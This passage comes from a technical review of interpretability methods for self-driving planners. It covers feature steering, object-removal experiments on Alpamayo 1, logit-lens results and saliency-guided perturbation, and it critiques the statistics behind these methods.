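If the features that respond to red lights also cause braking, measurements of their response and of their effect on braking should agree. The measurements had the expected signs in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% from guessing. The correlation between them was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. A feature's response to red lights is therefore weak evidence that it makes the car brake. The researchers acknowledge that some features that respond to the image have no clear effect on braking.

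They also tested whether ordinary driving data predict the effect of steering. For each of 270 features, they compared the correlation between the feature's activity and the plan in unedited scenes with the effect of increasing it.

| Property of the plan | Same direction | Correlation across features |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways displacement | 59.7% | 0.69 |
| Braking | 56.7% | 0.43 |
| Curvature | 40.3% | −0.29 |

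For curvature, the observed correlation was in the wrong direction more often than the right one. For sideways displacement, the correlation dropped from 0.69 to 0.35 when calculated on ranks instead of values, so a few features with large effects probably account for much of the agreement.

Some features reliably controlled the plan. Increasing feature 137 raised braking in all 64 scenes tested. Yet this feature belongs to a group that is most active when the car is driving fast on a straight road, where the planner brakes slightly less than average. An engineer relying on observation alone might have labelled it "fast driving". The difference may arise because a car has to be moving before it can brake.

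The steering results would be stronger with a control that pushes the activations by the same amount in random directions. The study of puzzle-solving networks included a random control, which changed the study's conclusion.

### Following a removed object through Alpamayo 1

An intervention can also change the path without obviously changing the activations. Panda and colleagues compared Alpamayo 1's activations before and after erasing each object from the image. They focused on the last position in the language model's sequence, a token after which the path-generating module takes over. They again measured the difference as 1 minus the cosine similarity, which is 0 if the two activation vectors point in the same direction.

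They split the removals by whether the change at this token was above or below its median, and did the same for the change in the best path's error against the human driver's path.

| | Large change in error | Small change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Large change at the token | 33.0% | 16.9% |
| Small change at the token | 16.9% | 33.1% |

Panda and colleagues call the removals at the bottom left "silent" and conclude that the removed objects affected the path by a route that bypasses the token. This is possible because the path module uses the language model's internal state, not just one token. If they're right, an engineer who monitored only that token would miss the effect of these objects.

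The 16.9% figure depends on splitting the removals at the medians. Each median puts half of the removals on each side, so the two 16.9% groups have to be the same size. If the change in activity at the token and the change in error were unrelated, each of the four groups would contain 25% of the removals. The result therefore shows that the two changes are related, but only loosely. It doesn't show that 16.9% of objects influence the path without affecting the token.

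A small change at the token may also be enough to move the path. The median change was 0.0002, or an angle of about 1.1 degrees between the two vectors. If the path module is sensitive to changes in that direction, the edit could move the path through the token alone. Copying the token's original activation into the edited run would help distinguish the explanations. If the path then returned to its original position, the small difference at the token would be responsible.

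The researchers report that the path module amplifies the differences it receives by an average factor of 115 to 180, depending on the type of object. If the factor compares cosine measures, it exaggerates the change in angle, because this measure grows with the square of a small angle. For example, turning a vector by 0.2 radians instead of 0.02 makes the angle ten times larger but raises the measure a hundredfold, from 0.0002 to 0.02.

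Panda and colleagues also tried the logit lens, which translates a language model's intermediate activations into probabilities for words. Removing a bus should make the word "bus" less likely at that position, but the probabilities changed by only about 0.00001, and "bus" sometimes became more likely. They conclude that the model doesn't represent objects as words at any layer. It seems safer to conclude only that the logit lens can't show how the model represents them. Removing buses changed the path more than removing any other common type of object, so the model must have used some information about them.

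### Using cheaper tools to choose the edits

Attention is fast enough to use while driving. Renz and colleagues measured about 11 ms for one run of PlanT, and a single run gives attention weights for every object. At that speed, 31 runs for a scene with 30 objects would take about a third of a second if done one after another, and 341 runs would take nearly four seconds. Those delays are too long for a system that decides which objects to track most closely, but acceptable for an engineer investigating a crash.

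Removal also doesn't always require rerunning the whole network. In their CADET audit, Guo and colleagues reran only SparseDrive's final planning stage, but this can miss effects that pass through the earlier stages.

Saliency maps can also point to things nobody thought to edit. An engineer who removes only detected vehicles and pedestrians will never test whether the network relies on a fence, a gleam on a facade or a smear on the lens. A saliency map scores every pixel, so it may highlight any of these. Sparse autoencoders similarly find features inside the network without a list of properties to look for.

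*PerturbationDrive* (2026) uses a saliency map, computed by default with Grad-CAM, to choose which pixels to alter. It blurs, covers or otherwise changes the most highlighted pixels, and can do the same to the least highlighted pixels or to an equal number of random ones. If changing the highlighted pixels affects the driving no more than changing random ones, the map is a poor guide to what the network relies on.

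The engineer also needs to test areas that score low on the saliency map or attention weights, because otherwise she can't discover whether they affect the plan. Suppose a set of recordings contains 10,000 objects, and 500 of them receive high attention. She removes each of those 500 and finds that 200 affect the plan. She then removes 500 objects chosen at random from the other 9,500 and finds that 5 affect it. That suggests about 95 of the 9,500 are relevant, so roughly 68% of all relevant objects (200 of 295) received high attention. This estimate takes 1,000 removals, while testing every object would take 10,000.
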